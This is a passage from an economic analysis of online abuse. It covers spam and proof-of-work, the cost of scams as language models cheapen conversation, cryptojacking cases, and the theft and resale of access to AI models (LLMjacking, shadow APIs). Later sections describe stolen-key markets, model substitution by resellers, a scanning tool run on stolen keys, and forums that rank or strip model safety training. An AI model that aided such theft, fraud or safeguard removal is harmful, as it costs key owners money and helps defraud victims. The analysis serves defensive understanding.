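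A later version has only two charges, one high and one low. In *The Economics of Proof-of-Work* (2007), Liu simulates it with a filter that catches 99% of spam and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate email. In the simulation, spammers spend about 349 seconds of computing time per email and honest senders about 52. The ratio is less than seven, although Liu says elsewhere in the article that spammers should spend ten times as much as everyone else.

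Both versions depend on catching hijacked computers quickly, because whoever hijacks a computer also gains the use of its good record. Evidence from Storm suggests that this was possible. Of the Storm computers that reported their deliveries, 81% appeared on one widely used blacklist. Of those added to the list during the study, half were added within an hour and a half of receiving their instructions.

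The harder question is what the puzzle adds, since a mail provider whose filter recognises 99% of spam can already delete it. Liu's best answer is that filters tend to distrust mail from new addresses, and a puzzle gives an honest newcomer a way to get through. This is useful, but much less than the end of spam that supporters of proof of work had hoped for.

Proof of work also needed almost everyone to adopt it, because a recipient who insists on puzzles loses email from everyone whose software doesn't solve them. Microsoft developed a version called Penny Black, which relied on central servers that could have revealed who was writing to whom. Liu doubted that Microsoft's competitors would accept this. Clayton recalls in *Proof of Work is the worst way to do a BlockChain* that in 2004 Bill Gates was promising an end to spam within months. By 2007, few people had adopted proof of work for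 email. Mail providers relied on filters and blacklists instead, and some later efforts targeted the banks that processed spammers' card payments.

### Why some scammers sound absurd

Sending an email is nearly free, but a scammer may have to spend weeks writing to each person who replies. Herley argues that this is why Nigerian scammers tell stories that put off all but the most gullible. A pharmacy spammer doesn't need to put people off, because the website takes the orders.

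Suppose a scammer writes to a million people, ten of whom would eventually pay $2,000 each. A believable email draws replies from all ten and from 2,000 others, while an absurd one draws replies from only six of the ten and from 50 others. The numbers are invented, but they show how the choice between the two emails depends on the cost of a conversation. If each conversation costs $20, which is less than three hours' pay at the American minimum wage, the believable email loses money.

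| Email | Replies | Revenue | Profit at $20 per conversation | Profit at $0.16 per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believable | 2,010 | $20,000 | −$20,200 | about $19,700 |
| Absurd | 56 | $12,000 | $10,880 | about $12,000 |

In the last column, a language model replaces the human writer. A conversation of 100 exchanges, each adding 200 tokens, takes about a million input tokens if the software resends the whole history each time. On DeepSeek V4.1 Flash this costs about 16 cents, even without caching. The scammer no longer has a reason to discourage replies, so the believable email becomes the better choice and ten people lose money instead of six.

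Herley's argument is theoretical, and he had no records of who replied to which emails. A writer on the blog flyingpenguin objects that the victims have mostly been well-educated people such as professors, doctors and lawyers. This is a fair objection to the word "gullible", but the argument depends only on people who reply to an absurd story being more likely to pay than people who reply to a believable one.

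Schneier and Raghavan (2023), in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*, expected language models to have this effect. They wrote that one scammer could now run hundreds or thousands of cons in parallel. In a passage quoted by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2023), they add that a subtle and flexible scammer has many more potential victims than one with a ridiculous story. There is now some evidence that models can do this work. WIRED's *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* (2026) describes a study of romance scams that end in fake investments. Researchers compared chatbots with human operators in the trust-building stage, which can take months, and a chatbot passed as human.

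Cheap AI conversation also helps people who want to waste scammers' time. Herley suggested using false positives, people who respond but never pay, to make scams unprofitable. In *Victim as a Service*, Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues (2025) built a system that uses a language model to keep online scammers talking, so that researchers can study their tactics at scale. In the invented example, 2,000 fake victims would cost a scammer with human staff $40,000, but a scammer who also uses a model only $320. Fake victims therefore do the most damage while scammers still employ people, or when they keep the scammer busy at a stage that still needs a person, such as arranging the payment.

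### From email to language models

The provider of a closed model can charge for use much more easily than anyone could charge for email, because it already bills for every token and nobody else has to adopt a new system. Dwork and Naor regretted that their puzzles did nothing useful except deter, whereas customers who buy tokens get work they want done. A better-written message may bring in more money, which gives attackers a reason to pay that email stamps never gave them. Open-weight models have no single seller, so nobody can set a minimum price.

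Storm's operators could have solved puzzles on any home computer, but a model like DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is too large to run on one. Someone who wants free use of a strong model has to steal an account or a server instead. But small models run on good home computers and might be enough for a simple scam.

Raising the price does even less against a stolen account than a harder puzzle did against a stolen computer, because the harder puzzle at least slowed the thief down. If a provider doubles its price per token, a thief with someone else's key can still use as many tokens as before, and the owner's bill doubles. The higher price limits the thief only if the account has a spending cap, which the thief then reaches sooner.

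A uniform charge is also a worse fit for language models than it was for email. Spammers sent far more emails than almost anyone else, so a charge per email fell most heavily on them. Many of the heaviest users of language models are ordinary businesses, while a fraudster who makes hundreds of dollars per target may spend only a few dollars on tokens for each. If the price rose, the businesses would leave long before the fraudster did.

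## Cryptojacking: mining on other people's computers

Criminals who control other people's computers can earn money without sending spam by using the computers to mine cryptocurrency. Security researchers call this cryptojacking when the owner hasn't agreed to it. Miners compete to solve puzzles like those in Back's Hashcash, and the first to solve one receives newly created coins. Most miners join a pool, which divides the coins according to how much computing each member contributed.

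Cryptojackers prefer Monero because its payments are hard to trace and its mining puzzle suits ordinary processors. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil (2019), in *A First Look at the Crypto-Mining Malware Ecosystem*, analysed 4.5 million malware samples and found 2,235 campaigns that had mined about $58 million worth of Monero. Ten of those campaigns mined $38 million of the total. The Bitcoin addresses the researchers could check had earned less than $5,000, because home computers have almost no chance of a reward when competing with the specialised chips that legitimate Bitcoin miners use.

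### Why theft pays when renting would not

People who mine cryptocurrency on their own computers profit only if the coins are worth more than the electricity and hardware. A cryptojacker makes the computer's owner pay for both, so the coins only have to be worth more than the cost of getting access.

*End-to-End Analysis of In-Browser Cryptojacking* (2018) measured what a mining script on a web page earns from a visitor's device. In 85 minutes at close to full speed, a Windows machine earned the site 0.064 cents and used 0.45 cents' worth of electricity. At that rate, mining a dollar of coins at home would cost about $7 in electricity. The site's owner still gains because they don't pay for the visitor's electricity.

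Criminals who buy access to infected computers can still make a profit. At the Windows machine's rate, a criminal who paid the 10 to 18 cents per machine that Herley mentions would earn it back after 9 to 17 days of nonstop mining. Over that time, the owner would pay between 70 cents and $1.27 for the extra power. The comparison is rough because the prices come from different years and malware can mine faster than a browser script.

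The gap between what mining costs and what it earns is wider on rented servers. TeamTNT broke into badly secured servers to mine Monero. *The Real Cost of Cryptomining* (Lang, 2022) reports that the cloud security company Sysdig traced about 40 coins, worth $8,100, to ten of TeamTNT's wallets. Sysdig then mined Monero on servers rented from Amazon, in many configurations, at a median cost of about $11,000 per coin. At that rate, TeamTNT's coins would have cost more than $430,000 to mine, or $53 for every dollar earned.

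Sysdig estimated the $53 figure without seeing the victims' bills. The estimate assumes that all the coins were mined on servers at Amazon's prices, although TeamTNT broke into many kinds of machine. It also treats all the computing as an extra expense. Mining in the idle time of a server that the owner already rents by the hour may not raise the bill at all, whereas starting new servers on the owner's account adds their full price. The ratio would also have been half as high if Monero had been worth twice as much as it was in April 2022. The figure is therefore better evidence of what TeamTNT would have had to pay for the computing than of what its victims lost.

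A court case gives a much lower ratio. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme* (2025), Charles Parks obtained more than $3.5 million of computing from two cloud providers in 2021, never paid for it, and used it to mine nearly $1 million in Ether, Litecoin and Monero. He had persuaded the providers to give him more computing power than a new customer would normally get. Powerful graphics chips may explain part of the difference, since Lang notes that mining on them is more profitable and that most cloud servers lack them. If Parks had paid his bills, he would still have lost $2.50 for every dollar of coins he mined. The court sentenced him to a year and a day in prison and ordered him to forfeit $500,000.

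### Free trials and free build services

Miners can also avoid the bill by signing up for a provider's free computing. Many of the free offers they used came from build services, which run programmers' code on the provider's servers to assemble and test it. A miner can submit mining software instead.

This became a serious problem when coin prices soared. LayerCI, a small build service, pointed out in 2021 that cryptocurrencies' total value had risen from $190 billion to $2 trillion in little more than a year. It estimated that one user, apparently in Vietnam, was earning $2.50 a month from each mining program running on a rival's free service, so running 60 at once would bring in as much as a full-time job there. The Record's *Crypto-mining gangs are running amok on free cloud computing platforms* (2021) lists ten providers with the same problem. An engineer at one of them said that some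 people even paid for accounts to mine on, because the fee was far below what Amazon charged for the same computing.

The largest known case is PURPLEURCHIN. Sysdig's *The Discovery of a Massive Cryptomining Operation Leveraging GitHub Actions* (Morin, 2022) reported more than 30 accounts on GitHub, a site where programmers store and test code, about 2,000 on the hosting service Heroku, and 900 on a build service called Buddy. A few months later, Unit 42's *PurpleUrchin Bypasses CAPTCHA and Steals Cloud Platform Resources* (2023) put the operation's total at more than 130,000 accounts, including 100,723 on Heroku. In November 2022, the group's software was opening three to five GitHub accounts a minute.

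Each account earned only about two cents a month. Morin estimates that a free GitHub account costs the provider $15 a month, and that the group would have needed several thousand of them to earn $137. A paying customer would have been charged about $103,000 for the same computing, or roughly $750 for every dollar of coins. Dividing $103,000 by $15 gives nearly 6,900 account-months, over which the $137 is spread. LayerCI's figure of $2.50 is more than a hundred times higher, partly because coins were worth more in 2021 and partly because a free GitHub account includes only about 33 hours of computing a month. At two cents an account, paying anyone to fill in the sign-up form would lose money, so the scheme can work only if software opens the accounts.

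| Case | Cost of the computing | Value of the coins | Cost per dollar of coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parks, unpaid cloud accounts | over $3.5 million | nearly $1 million | about $3.50 |
| One website visitor, 85 minutes | 0.45 cents | 0.064 cents | $7 |
| TeamTNT, hijacked servers | $430,000 | $8,100 | $53 |
| Free GitHub accounts (estimate) | $103,000 | $137 | about $750 |

The website visitor's cost is only electricity. The other costs are based on what cloud customers pay, which is more than the provider spends on the computing.

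Providers responded by adding requirements for free users or ending their free plans. From May 2021, GitLab (2021) required new free users to supply a bank card before they could use its build servers. It didn't charge the card, and it later limited the free minutes for public projects too. GitLab admitted that it would never fully solve the problem, but expected each barrier to make abuse "more difficult and expensive". Docker (2021), whose service packages software, saw its build hours double in April 2021 and closed about 10,000 accounts for mining. About 2,200 more miners appeared the following week, and Docker ended free automatic builds in June. Heroku ended its free plans in November 2022, citing the "extraordinary amount of effort" that fraud and abuse required, though it didn't mention mining. Its cheapest hosting plan then cost $7 a month, hundreds of times what PURPLEURCHIN could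 expect to earn from a GitHub account.

People can pass a card check with stolen or fake card details. Unit 42 concluded that PURPLEURCHIN had done this after finding unpaid balances on some of the group's accounts, one of them $190. Meanwhile, honest programmers lost free services that many open-source projects had relied on.

### The closure of Coinhive

Coinhive was a legal service that let website owners mine Monero in their visitors' browsers, as an alternative to advertising. Criminals added its script to sites they had hacked, and many site owners used it without telling visitors. *Analyzing In-browser Cryptojacking* (Saad and Mohaisen, 2023) found that about 82% of 5,703 mining sites collected in 2017 and 2018 used Coinhive. The service's closure in March 2019 shows what happens when computing stays free for criminals but becomes harder to turn into money.

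Browser mining collapsed after the closure. Varlioglu, Gonen and colleagues (2020) rechecked 2,770 sites that had been mining before it and found only 24 still doing so. They used the scripts on those 24 to find 632 other mining sites, so the practice had not died out. Saad and Mohaisen later found 620 of their 5,703 sites still active, or 11%, compared with less than 1% in the earlier check. Neither figure isolates the effect of the closure, because hacked sites get cleaned up and small sites disappear anyway.

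The security company SonicWall counts attacks that its customers' equipment detects. Its *Cryptojacking in 2019* (2019) reports 52.7 million cryptojacking attacks in the first half of that year, and its *Cryptojacking Crumbles* reports a 78% drop in the second half. The timing of the drop is odd, since Coinhive had already been closed for most of the first half. Some of the 52.7 million detections may have been leftover scripts that no longer earned money.

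The closure was also a poor natural experiment, because Coinhive shut down for reasons that hurt other miners too. In a statement quoted by The Hacker News (2019), Coinhive said Monero had lost over 85% of its value within a year. The combined computing speed of Coinhive's users had also fallen by more than half after Monero last changed its puzzle, and another change was due on March 9, the day after the service closed. Each change forces criminals to update the mining software on every computer they have infected.

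Malware that mines outside the browser doesn't need Coinhive, so it offers a rough comparison. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil found that 10.7% of the campaigns they studied were still active after the puzzle change in October 2018, and only 3.5% after the one in March 2019. About two thirds of the surviving campaigns stopped over the same months, though the data end in April, so a few of these may only have been slow to update. Much of the fall in browser mining would probably have happened even if Coinhive had stayed open.

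Some attackers seem to have moved to other targets. IBM saw nearly twice as many browser attacks as mining malware in 2018, but the balance began to shift back toward malware in early 2019, before the closure. IBM suggests that low coin prices had made mining in browsers, which is slow, less worthwhile. The security company Malwarebytes called cryptojacking against consumers "essentially extinct" in early 2019, according to BreakerMag, but saw more of it against businesses. Criminals had also put mining code on hacked internet routers, so that it reached every device connected to them. By May, Malwarebytes still found several hundred such routers, far fewer than before (*Cryptojacking in the post-Coinhive era*, 2019). These totals are consistent with the same people changing methods, but also with browser miners giving up while others started attacking servers.

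### Does mining follow the price of coins?

If revenue matters even when the computing is free, cryptojacking should rise and fall with the price of coins. Nick Biasini of Cisco Talos, a security research group, tested this in 2021 by comparing Monero's price since 2018 with the number of mining alerts on customers' networks. The two curves were almost identical apart from one brief dip in the price, and alerts peaked when the price did. This surprised Biasini, who had expected criminals to take longer to set up their operations. Saad and Mohaisen cite a similar finding by Symantec, which linked a 163% rise in attacks in the second quarter of 2020 to coin prices.

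Palo Alto Networks' *Top Takeaways from the Unit 42 Cloud Threat Report* (2021) reports the opposite over part of the same period. The share of organisations with signs of cryptojacking fell from 23% in the third quarter of 2020 to 17% between December and February, while coin prices were rising. The company warned that it had too little data for a firm conclusion. CoinDesk reports that the company's researchers saw the fewest mining connections when prices were highest. They suggested that miners might be accumulating coins while prices were low and selling them later. They also thought businesses had begun to secure their cloud servers better.

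Later attack counts track cryptocurrency prices even less closely. Prices fell sharply in 2022, yet SonicWall (2023) counted a record 139.3 million attacks, 43% more than the year before. In 2023 the count rose another 659%, to more than a billion, an increase far too large for that year's change in prices to explain. SonicWall says in its 2023 report that it changes its data sources and revises past figures, so part of the increase may come from how it counts.

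The price of a coin is also an incomplete measure of what a miner earns. Mining puzzles get harder as more computers join the network, so that new coins appear at a steady rate. If the price and the amount of computing on the network both double, an hour on a stolen server earns the same as before. A better test would compare attacks with the earnings from an hour of mining and account for the number of poorly secured servers. None of these companies did that. Biasini's curves are good evidence of a link between price and cryptojacking from 2018 to 2021, but the later counts show that price alone doesn't predict the amount of cryptojacking.

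### Predictions for language models

TeamTNT mined less than two cents' worth of cryptocurrency for each dollar of computing it used. If shifting the cost to someone else makes such wasteful uses worthwhile, people with stolen or free access to a language model will also use it for jobs that would lose money at list price. Evidence that thieves run only jobs that would also be profitable for paying customers would count against this prediction.

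Even when thieves get computing for free, the revenue it brings in should still limit what they do with it. Cryptojackers stopped mining Bitcoin, and later stopped most browser mining, even though the computers cost them no more than before. Thefts of model access (LLMjacking) should likewise become rarer if the access earns less, even if accounts remain as easy to steal.

Free offers should attract abuse whenever an account is worth more to the abuser than it costs to open. If so, a more generous free tier will bring in more fake accounts, and a new check at one provider will push some abusers to its competitors. A check that costs the abuser ten cents per account would have stopped PURPLEURCHIN, but it wouldn't stop someone who could earn $5 from each account.

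These predictions need care because mined coins, unlike a model's output, are already money. Biasini notes that mining is one of the few kinds of malicious software whose earnings anyone can measure directly. PURPLEURCHIN automated the sale of its coins. Stolen bank logins are harder to turn into money because, as Unit 42 points out, their value depends on who owns the account and whether the thief can get the money out. A phishing email written by a language model is harder still, because someone has to fall for it first. This may be why some criminals with free access to an AI platform mined coins instead of using the models. *Google’s Vertex AI Platform Gets Freejacked* (Clark, 2023) describes one group that did this on Google's service for building and running AI models.

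Cryptojackers can also use any amount of computing, because they can sell the coins they mine. A fraudster who has run out of plausible victims or money mules has no use for more free AI tokens.

Model output can be far more valuable than mined cryptocurrency. Competition from efficient miners keeps the return on mining below the price of a rented server, so cryptojackers depend on someone else paying for the computing. Nothing similar ties the proceeds of a fraud to the cost of the tokens used to commit it. The invented company fraud, for example, is profitable even when the tokens are bought at list price.

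Thieves who have no fraud of their own to run can sell the stolen access instead. If they find buyers at a tenth of the list price, they earn ten cents for each dollar billed to the victim, about five times what TeamTNT earned per dollar billed by mining.

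## Stolen, free and resold access to models

Some LLMjacking thieves run their own jobs on the stolen access, and others sell it. The sellers have built a market in which one group steals the access, another resells it and a third uses it. Prices at each stage are a better guide to what attackers pay for inference than victims' bills are.

### From estimated losses to real bills

In May 2024 Sysdig, the company that had traced TeamTNT's coins, described thieves using stolen cloud logins to reach several companies' models. According to MSSP Alert, a security trade publication, Sysdig noted that one attempt to use a Claude model could have cost the victim more than $46,000 a day if nobody had noticed. Later that year, Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* put the potential cost at over $100,000 a day for the most advanced models of the time. Both figures are early estimates of what a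 victim could lose. MSSP Alert also mentions a victim who owed $30,000 after three hours, a faster rate than either estimate.

By 2026, actual bills had reached this scale. Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026) describes a small Mexican company that normally spent about $180 a month on AI. In February, someone got hold of its Google API key and ran up $82,314 in charges in about two days. By early March, Google had not reduced the bill.

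In March, someone stole an API key from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, through a web app that one of its researchers had accidentally left open to the public (METR, 2026). Over three weeks, the thief used about $600,000 worth of credits. The model's developer had given METR the credits for free, so METR owed nothing. Nobody noticed the theft during that time, partly because METR's staff were used to enormous token use and spurious error messages. The free credits made the loss worse because METR had no natural ceiling on spending, and it had no way to set a limit on that kind of key.

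The largest bills appear in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), which draws on cases that Google's incident response company, Mandiant, handled that year. Muncaster (2026), in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, quotes its main figures of more than $100,000 in charges in a single day and totals of up to $1 million before the victims cut off the thieves. In several cases, the thieves switched on an AI service that the victim had never enabled. Duggan (2026), in *Google Put Numbers on LLMjacking*, points out that Google doesn't give the number of victims or their total losses. Google chose to publish these large cases, so they are weak evidence about the typical theft.

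Thieves have good reason to use stolen access quickly because they can't know how long it will last. *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* (Shivam, 2026) describes a May 2026 theft that the security company CrowdStrike studied. The thief sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes before a rate limit slowed the traffic. The requests varied in length and went to several models, and CrowdStrike thinks many came from a reseller's customers.

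CrowdStrike also reports "cost harvesting", in which an attacker runs up the victim's bill to do financial harm. A higher list price makes this attack more damaging.

### From theft to resale

Stolen logins are cheap. An older eSentire report, *Hackers are stealing GenAI credentials*, puts the price of a "stealer log" at $10. Each log holds everything that malware has captured from one person's browser, so it includes a login for an AI service only if that person had one. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* examines a batch of stolen data that contained thousands of still-valid login sessions for technology and AI companies, but only dozens of working API keys.

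Many owners expose their keys by accident. Cyble's *When AI Secrets Go Public* (2026) reports that more than 5,000 public code repositories and about 3,000 live websites leaked ChatGPT keys.

Thieves also attack companies that hold keys for many customers. *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026) counts at least nine such companies that disclosed security incidents in October 2026. One of them, Zeabur, is shutting down as a result. Read and McCarthy, who work for the security company Wiz, traced two stolen business keys to one of the break-ins. Someone tested both keys within half an hour of the theft. The thieves then kept checking that the keys still worked, and heavy use of one key began only four days later.

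Some thieves sell keys directly on criminal forums. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes two sellers who were new to these markets but quickly attracted interest and endorsements. Many people on these forums seem to know little about the product, and they ask each other for help with basic setup.

Other thieves supply resellers, who pool access from many accounts and sell it as a single service. Customers never see the keys. Google calls these services "LLM Mixers". Chinese-language resellers are known as transfer stations, and Unit 42 found many of them advertising on ordinary marketplaces such as Taobao. One advertisement offers Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for 32.9 yuan, or less than $5. Buying tokens at full price and selling them at a discount would lose money, so many operators use stolen accounts. Unit 42 has seen a transfer station start using a leaked key within minutes.

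*Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026), from the security company Pillar Security, describes one supply chain for resold access. It reports 35,000 attack sessions against decoy AI servers that Pillar set up in December 2025 and January 2026. Bots searched the internet for unprotected servers, and computers linked to a commercial marketplace tested what the bots had found, usually two to eight hours later. The marketplace then sold access to models from more than 30 providers at 40% to 60% below the official price. The evidence connecting the bots to the marketplace is largely the timing of these tests. The count of 35,000 also overstates the trade in model access, because by late January 60% of the traffic came from a separate group that was looking for a way into companies' internal systems.

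Jet Night, the reseller at the center of Google's report, charges a flat fee of about $60 a month for its unlimited plan. Duggan puts the usual price of a legitimate equivalent at $100 to $250. David (2026) reports in *LLMjacking* that Google believes Jet Night depends on stolen keys. One victim received a bill for nearly $1 million. Jet Night would have needed more than 16,000 subscribers to cover that bill with one month's fees.

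Google also reports that the thieves made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours. The victim's million-dollar loss probably built up over a longer period, because losing that much in eight hours would mean about $2 per request and a daily loss ten times Google's headline figure of $100,000.

*Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the largest discount, which comes from research by the security company Bitsight. One reseller on criminal forums charged $0.053 per million input tokens for GLM, a Chinese open-weight model officially priced at $1.12.

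| Seller | Product | Price | Official price | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bizarre Bazaar's marketplace | Models from over 30 providers | varies | varies | 40–60% |
| Jet Night | Unlimited use for a month | about $60 | $100–250 | 40–76% |
| Reseller in Bitsight's study | A million input tokens on GLM | $0.053 | $1.12 | 95% |

The discount on GLM doesn't necessarily mean that access was stolen. Anyone with suitable servers can run the model, so the reseller may have found cheaper computing. It may instead be supplying a smaller model under GLM's name.

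A discount of this size can make a low-value attack profitable. The hypothetical bulk scam lost money when inference cost 50 cents per target, and would make a profit only if that cost fell below 20 cents. A 60% discount would lower the cost to 20 cents, so the scammer would only break even, while a 95% discount would lower it to 2.5 cents and leave a profit of 17.5 cents per target.

### The effective price

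People who buy stolen keys don't know which ones will work or for how long. The useful measure is the effective price, which is what the attacker pays per million tokens that they actually get to use:

effective price = cost of acquiring access ÷ millions of usable tokens before cut-off

Suppose a forum sells keys for $30 each, and 5% of them work. A buyer needs 20 keys on average to find one that works, which costs $600. If that key yields 100 million tokens before the owner or the provider shuts it off, the effective price is $6 per million tokens. If it yields 10 billion, the price is $0.06 per million.

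The job in the report's first example, with five million tokens of input and half a million of output, costs $60 on Claude Fable 5.2, or about $11 per million tokens. A key with an effective price of $6 per million saves the buyer less than half of that. The agent's run of 1,000 steps cost about $34 with caching, or $2.70 per million, so for that work the buyer would have done better to pay Anthropic. Only the longer-lasting key is a bargain. At $0.06 per million, it costs a third as much as the first job would on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and it probably gives access to a much better model.

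The thief's costs therefore depend heavily on the owner's precautions. A $1,000 spending cap would cut off a key used for the first kind of job on Fable 5.2 after about 90 million tokens, which is close to the worse of the two cases.

How often do leaked keys work? Fishbein (2026), in *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference*, collected 647 keys for the security company Intezer. They came from apps and other files that people had uploaded to VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware. About 99.5% of the keys were dead. Only three still worked, all of them for Google's Gemini. If a buyer paid $30 each for keys of this quality, a live one would cost about $6,500:

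| Share of $30 keys that work | Cost per live key | Effective price if each yields 100 million tokens | Effective price if each yields 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (invented) | $600 | $6.00 | $0.06 |
| 0.46% (Intezer's sample) | about $6,500 | about $65 | about $0.65 |

The keys in Intezer's sample are probably much worse than the ones thieves sell. Many of the files were old, and Fishbein suspects that AI companies scan VirusTotal for their own keys and cancel any they find. The three live keys had all arrived recently. Other searches have found far more working keys. The Daily Perspective's *Google's $82,000 Wake-Up Call* (2026) reports that the company Truffle Security found 2,863 live Google keys exposed online. This doesn't contradict Intezer's result, because the figure doesn't show what share of keys were dead. A thief who can test keys automatically may not mind discarding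 200 for every one that works if they cost nothing to collect. At the same failure rate, someone paying $30 per key would spend about $6,000 for each working one.

The better evidence on how much a live key yields comes from Wiz. On one of the two keys that Read and McCarthy followed, the thieves made about 800,000 requests in 30 hours before the key stopped working for them, and about 90% succeeded. Wiz's report doesn't give a token total. If each successful request used 12,600 tokens, the figure ModelCompare assumes for one step of an agent's work, the key would have yielded about nine billion, close to the better of the two invented cases. However, Wiz chose this case as an example, and security companies rarely write about keys that stop working after an hour.

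### Free plans and unguarded servers

Attackers can also get inference without stealing or buying a key. Fishbein lists AI providers whose free plans don't require a bank card and usually ask for only a throwaway email address. One provider allows 20 requests a day, and another allows a billion tokens a month but requires a phone number. People who want more can open more accounts.

A billion tokens would cost about $40 on a small model such as gpt-oss-20b, if most of them are input. PURPLEURCHIN opened 130,000 free accounts even though it made only two cents a month from each. A free AI account can therefore be worth far more than a free build account, but only to someone who has a use for the tokens. Fishbein gives the example of LameHug, malware that sends requests to a model on a host with a free plan and uses the answers to explore infected computers and steal data.

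Unguarded servers are another source of free access. Several popular programs for running open-weight models don't ask for a password unless the owner sets one, so anyone who finds a server without one can use it. Fishbein cites a survey that found more than 175,000 exposed servers running one of these programs, Ollama. In Intezer's own scan of about 4,500 servers, some also passed requests to paid models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, with the charges going to the owner's account.

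Fishbein scores each source of inference from 0 to 5 for its value to an attacker. Exposed servers score 5 both for the supply of tokens and for letting the attacker choose a model that doesn't refuse harmful requests. Stolen keys score 1 on both, even though they give access to better models. The low score for supply may be too harsh because it relies on Intezer's 99.5% failure rate.

Using an exposed server saves an attacker little money, because most of these servers run ordinary open-weight models that are already very cheap to rent. The attacker mainly gains privacy, the freedom to choose a model that will comply with harmful requests, and a server that is already set up.

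### What the buyer actually gets

A reseller's customers send their requests to a stranger's server and have no direct way to check which model processes them. The reseller can make more money by substituting a cheaper model.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 "shadow APIs", services that resell access to well-known models, including to customers in countries where the official service is unavailable. It tested three of the most popular in depth. On a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash got about 84% right through Google's own service, while what was supposed to be the same model got about 37% through all three resellers.

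The researchers also used a technique that identifies a model from its answers to certain questions. Of the 24 combinations of reseller and model they tested, 11 failed the check, and another three differed substantially from the official version. Zhang and colleagues caution that a faulty connection can also produce bad answers, and that a match with a different model is strong evidence of substitution but not proof. They don't extend the result to the other 14 services.

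Still, a failure rate like this would cancel much of the discount. Suppose a reseller charges half the official price and 11 out of 24 purchases turn out to be the wrong model. Each genuine token then costs 92% of the official price, before counting the time the buyer wastes on bad answers. A scammer who only needs passable emails may not notice or care about the wrong model, but it would matter a lot to someone searching for software flaws, because a weaker model may find none.

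The services are unreliable in other ways. Four of the 17 had closed by the time Zhang and colleagues finished their paper, and anonymous individuals ran 15 of the 17. Jet Night has told its customers about outages. Unit 42 warns that operators can read everything customers send and use it to pick their next victims, so attackers who buy through a reseller are revealing their targets to another criminal.

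This lack of security has already harmed customers of criminal AI services. Pogorelec reports that a breach of WormGPT, a chatbot sold to criminals, exposed the email addresses and payment data of about 19,000 users.

### Developers, blocked users and criminals

Many people who buy resold access have no harmful purpose. Unit 42 says the customers of transfer stations are often developers looking for cheap inference. David, a security engineer, has seen many Reddit posts offering "unlimited premium AI" for around $20 a month, plainly meant for the general public.

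Others buy because they can't get the official service at any price. OpenAI doesn't offer its API in China, Russia or Iran. Zhang and colleagues found shadow APIs in the code behind 187 research papers, and most of the researchers worked in places such as China where access is restricted. Of 92 projects from two leading AI conferences that used language models through an API, 21 relied on at least one shadow API. A researcher in Beijing may be willing to pay more than the American list price, so a reseller there can attract buyers with convenience as well as a discount.

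Companies that want to copy a model are a third source of demand. They can collect many of its answers and train their own model on them, a process called distillation. Two of the companies broken into in October 2026 blamed an attempt at distillation.

People who find free access also use it for ordinary things. Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them* describes a decoy server that a researcher set up to see how intruders would use it. One intruder asked for an erotic novel, another tried to extract information from a microprocessor's manual, and a third collected social media posts about new security flaws, which could be the start of an attack or just a way to follow the news. This fits the prediction from cryptojacking that people with free access will use it for jobs they wouldn't pay for, though a few requests to one server are weak evidence. Jet Night's subscribers are in a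 similar position, because another million tokens cost them nothing once they have paid the $60.

Developers who buy stolen access for harmless work help criminals by giving thieves a steady income from stolen keys and by hiding harmful requests among thousands of harmless ones. But they also compete with criminals for the same stolen tokens, which keeps the price of those tokens above zero.

### A hacking tool that runs on stolen keys

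Bitsight's study is the clearest evidence of stolen access being used for crime rather than resold. Its researchers followed thousands of posts on 16 underground forums between February and August 2026. One seller advertised MONST3R-AI, an autonomous tool that looks for weaknesses in other people's computers. The seller doesn't supply a model, so buyers enter stolen OpenAI, Anthropic or Google keys, and the keys' owners pay for the scans.

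The seller claims the tool made 1,072 findings on 199 computers. Bitsight couldn't verify this, and "findings" in a security scan range from serious flaws to trivial issues. Pogorelec writes that the arrangement gets around the providers' safety training. A stolen key alone wouldn't do that, since it gives access to the same model the owner uses, with the same tendency to refuse.

The tool lets buyers set a budget cap, even though they aren't paying for the tokens. That makes sense only if they have another reason to limit their use, either because stolen tokens are scarce or because heavy use gets a key cancelled.

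Forum members were also turning to open-weight models such as GLM and DeepSeek, which need no key. Mentions of these models rose sharply over the seven months. Nobody can ban a user who runs such a model on a rented server. Members of Chinese- and Russian-language forums rank models by how readily they comply, and some remove the safety training themselves. They choose open-weight models more to avoid refusals and bans than to save money, since anyone with a stolen key already has tokens at someone else's expense.

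Online posts are a poor measure of crime, since a forum member who writes about DeepSeek may never have used it in an attack. The number of posts can also change for reasons other than the amount of crime. Bitsight found that AI-related discussion grew by 45% while mentions of ransomware fell by 49%, which it attributes partly to police takedowns and to criminals moving to private channels.

### Does theft make the price irrelevant?

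*Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) quotes John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, warning of "a deluge of cheap, autonomous attacks" if companies don't secure their accounts. On this view, prices don't limit anyone who can steal a key. The thief in the METR case used $600,000 worth of tokens in three weeks, which few criminals could have paid for.

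On the second reading, attackers who steal access avoid the official price but face other problems. They have to find a working key and may lose it in the middle of a job. Those who go to a reseller instead may get the wrong model. The effective price can be anywhere from almost nothing to more than the official price, and the buyer finds out only afterwards.

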